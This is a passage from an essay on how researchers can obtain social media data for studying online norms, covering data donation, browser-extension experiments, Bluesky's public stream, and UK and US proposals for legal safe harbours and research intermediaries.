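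It is unclear whether Arctic Shift, the successor to Pushshift, can continue after March 2027, because it would need either an agreement with Reddit or a way to scrape very fast. A smaller archive of ten or twenty subreddits would be much easier to maintain. It would be enough for a yearly test of moral judgement, but not for comparing norms across Reddit.

### Data donation

In a data donation, people ask a platform for a copy of the data it holds about them and pass it on to researchers. EU and UK law gives them a right to that copy, so a platform can't close this route the way it can close an API. The better tools open the file on the donor's device, pick out the fields the study needs and show them to the donor before sending anything.

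Donated data can include information that scrapers can't collect. A Reddit user's file lists their votes, which Reddit otherwise keeps private. A team could learn which verdicts a person supported on r/AmItheAsshole, then ask them why. But the file only links to other people's comments, so the team would still need another source for the text.

Many people refuse to share their data. For *Less than you think* (2019), Guess, Nagler and Tucker surveyed 3,500 Americans around the 2016 election and asked the Facebook users among them to share their profile data through an app. About 49% (1,331 people) agreed, and the researchers linked 1,191 of them to their data, about 44% of the Facebook users in the survey. In this sample, people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest age group did. If people who shared such articles were more reluctant to take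 part, the true amount of sharing was higher than the study measured.

That app used Facebook's API, so people could donate their data in a few clicks. Donors now usually have to request a file, wait for the platform to prepare it, find it and upload it, and some give up at each step. For *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations* (2022), van Driel and colleagues collected 110 Instagram files from 102 adolescents and found the work complex and laborious. A hundred donors can be plenty for a study of how teenagers spend their time on Instagram, but very few for a study of a community.

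Donation is weakest at capturing interactions between people, which are what norms govern. If 10% of a subreddit's members donate their data, and they are no more likely than anyone else to reply to one another, the researcher will have both sides of only about 1% of exchanges. Donation would work better for collecting new disputes, because people could contribute their own stories and consent to their use in testing AI models. Researchers would then have to pay a panel to supply the verdicts.

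Donors also can't consent for other people. A donor's file may include private messages from friends who don't know about the study, so researchers should filter those messages out before the file leaves the donor's device.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that can read and change the pages a volunteer visits. It records what the person was shown, including recommendations that a donated file may omit. It also lets researchers run experiments on a platform that has not agreed to them.

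Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. They recruited 1,256 volunteers for a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When a volunteer loaded the feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model to check them for hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic acts. The extension then moved such posts up or down, depending on the volunteer's group, and left the control group's feeds in their usual order.

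Volunteers rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The change was similar for both parties. The researchers compared this small shift to about three years of change in these feelings in the US population. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

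The design can show how a different feed changes people's feelings, which X's API never could because it only provided a record of what people posted. Piccardi's team also told people they were in a study, which the Zurich team on r/ChangeMyView had said it could not do. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because reordering a feed is easier to disclose than a fake persona. The volunteers used X on a computer, though, and many people mostly use it on a phone. People willing to install a researcher's software may differ from those who are unwilling.

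The legal position improved somewhat in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, the user is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. By analogy, a volunteer with an extension is the one visiting X, so the university would have a good answer to a claim under the anti-hacking law. The ruling concerned a temporary order against Perplexity, and it doesn't stop a platform from making a contract claim.

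Platforms can also close researchers' accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install an extension that collected political advertisements. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy, while the researchers said their extension collected only advertisements. Samuel writes that newer projects, such as the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, "can't be unilaterally shut down", which is probably too optimistic. Blocking a large panel of volunteers is harder than revoking one laboratory's API key, but a site redesign can suddenly break an extension, and volunteers may leave if they think they could lose their accounts.

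### Bluesky's public stream

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, publishes its posts as a live stream that anyone can read without an access key. Likes, follows and blocks are also public. A researcher can see who liked a rebuke and who blocked its author, whereas Reddit shows only a total score. The stream also includes deletions, so a team can remove a post from its own copy almost as soon as the author deletes it.

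Bluesky posts were openly available, but users didn't necessarily expect theirs to end up in a dataset. In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, published a collection of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research, including identifiers for the people who wrote them. After many users objected, van Strien took it down and acknowledged that it had violated principles of transparency and consent. Others then uploaded larger collections.

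Some of that anger was probably about AI companies in general, and a study of arguments on Bluesky would not train an AI model. But the users' complaint about the identifiers was fair, and most such studies could replace them with codes. Bluesky had done nothing to stop the collection, because its network is designed to let outsiders build on its data.

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed letting people state how others may reuse their posts. Users could give separate answers for generative AI training, bulk datasets, public archives and copying to other networks. Separating the first two would help researchers, since someone might refuse to let a company train on their posts but accept being in a research dataset. Like robots.txt, the preferences would only work if data collectors chose to honour them. They could also bias the data, because people who opt out may talk and argue differently from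 those who don't.

Bluesky can partly replace X for research on how people rebuke or support one another in public, because its posts, replies and reposts work similarly. Its users are a less convincing substitute for X's. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 4% of US adults said they used Bluesky, compared with 21% for X and 26% for Reddit. Many Bluesky users joined because they disliked what X had become, so researchers would struggle to find the political conflicts that made Twitter interesting.

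Bluesky is a poor substitute for Reddit. It has no equivalent of Reddit's several thousand communities with their own written rules and volunteer moderators, and its users don't label disputes with verdicts or award deltas to comments that change their minds. A researcher could collect Bluesky posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, but the replies would come mostly from friends and followers, who are more likely to be kind. These posts are still new text that anyone can check, so they are useful for a small held-out test, though AI companies can read the same stream and train on it.

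### Proposals in the UK

The UK may be closest to giving scraping and donation firmer legal support. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded data programme, published a report on access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the report's three main proposals. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the report's lead author, explains how they would develop.

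The taskforce wants regulators to give clearer guidance on scraping soon, and later wants a "safe harbour" in law, which would protect people from legal claims as long as they follow set conditions. It also wants standard procedures for data donation and, eventually, a way for people to share their data continuously instead of uploading a file once. Its largest proposal is an independent intermediary, created by statute, that would approve researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms don't make public.

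Ministers already have some of the powers they need. Section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create a framework for researchers' access, but only for research into "online safety matters". That might cover a study of chatbots that give harmful advice, but it wouldn't cover a study of why r/askscience dislikes jokes. The taskforce was also asked to look at online harms. So the UK could end up with the same gap as the EU, where researchers who study everyday norms have to justify their work by linking it to a more alarming problem. The scraping proposal could do more for this research, if Parliament doesn't write the same limit into the safe harbour.

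An intermediary would also take years. The taskforce proposes to settle its legal basis and governance first, and the government hasn't decided who would pay for it. Guidance on scraping wouldn't bind a US court, but it could come much sooner and would cost little, so it is the obvious place to start.

### Proposals in the United States

Boutopoulou notes that senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The 2023 version would have had the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data. It would also have protected researchers from legal claims over automated collection if they followed privacy rules. Senators first introduced the bill in 2021, and it still hasn't passed, so researchers can't rely on it when they plan studies.

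*Better Access*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, proposes a common standard for opening up "high-influence" public data through several routes at once. This is the data that matters most to public debate, such as widely seen posts and the accounts of politicians and large organisations. The standard protects ordinary users well and would restore much of what misinformation researchers lost when CrowdTangle closed. It would do little for research on norms, because the people who argue on r/AmItheAsshole are mostly anonymous and have little influence.

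### Objections to a safe harbour

Platforms' best objection is that they can't tell what a scraper is for. An AI company could claim to be doing research, or fund a university that passes the data on, and the platform would find out too late. A register of approved projects would solve most of this problem, because platforms could check crawlers against it. But it would also bring back some of the delay that made people want to scrape.

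Privacy advocates worry that a safe harbour would let researchers collect posts without the consent of the people who wrote them. Engelmayer took this concern seriously in Reddit's New York case, noting that the ability to delete a post helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility, and that scrapers undermine that ability. A safe harbour could require researchers to delete what users delete, but researchers would then have to keep revisiting the site to check, and Parliament would have to protect those visits too.

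An intermediary increases the risk to privacy because it could gather sensitive data about millions of people in one place, where hackers or a future government might want it. It could reduce this risk by sending approved analyses to the platforms and keeping only the results. This precaution seems excessive for public posts but right for viewing histories and private messages, even though researchers would have to rely on the platforms to run their analyses honestly.
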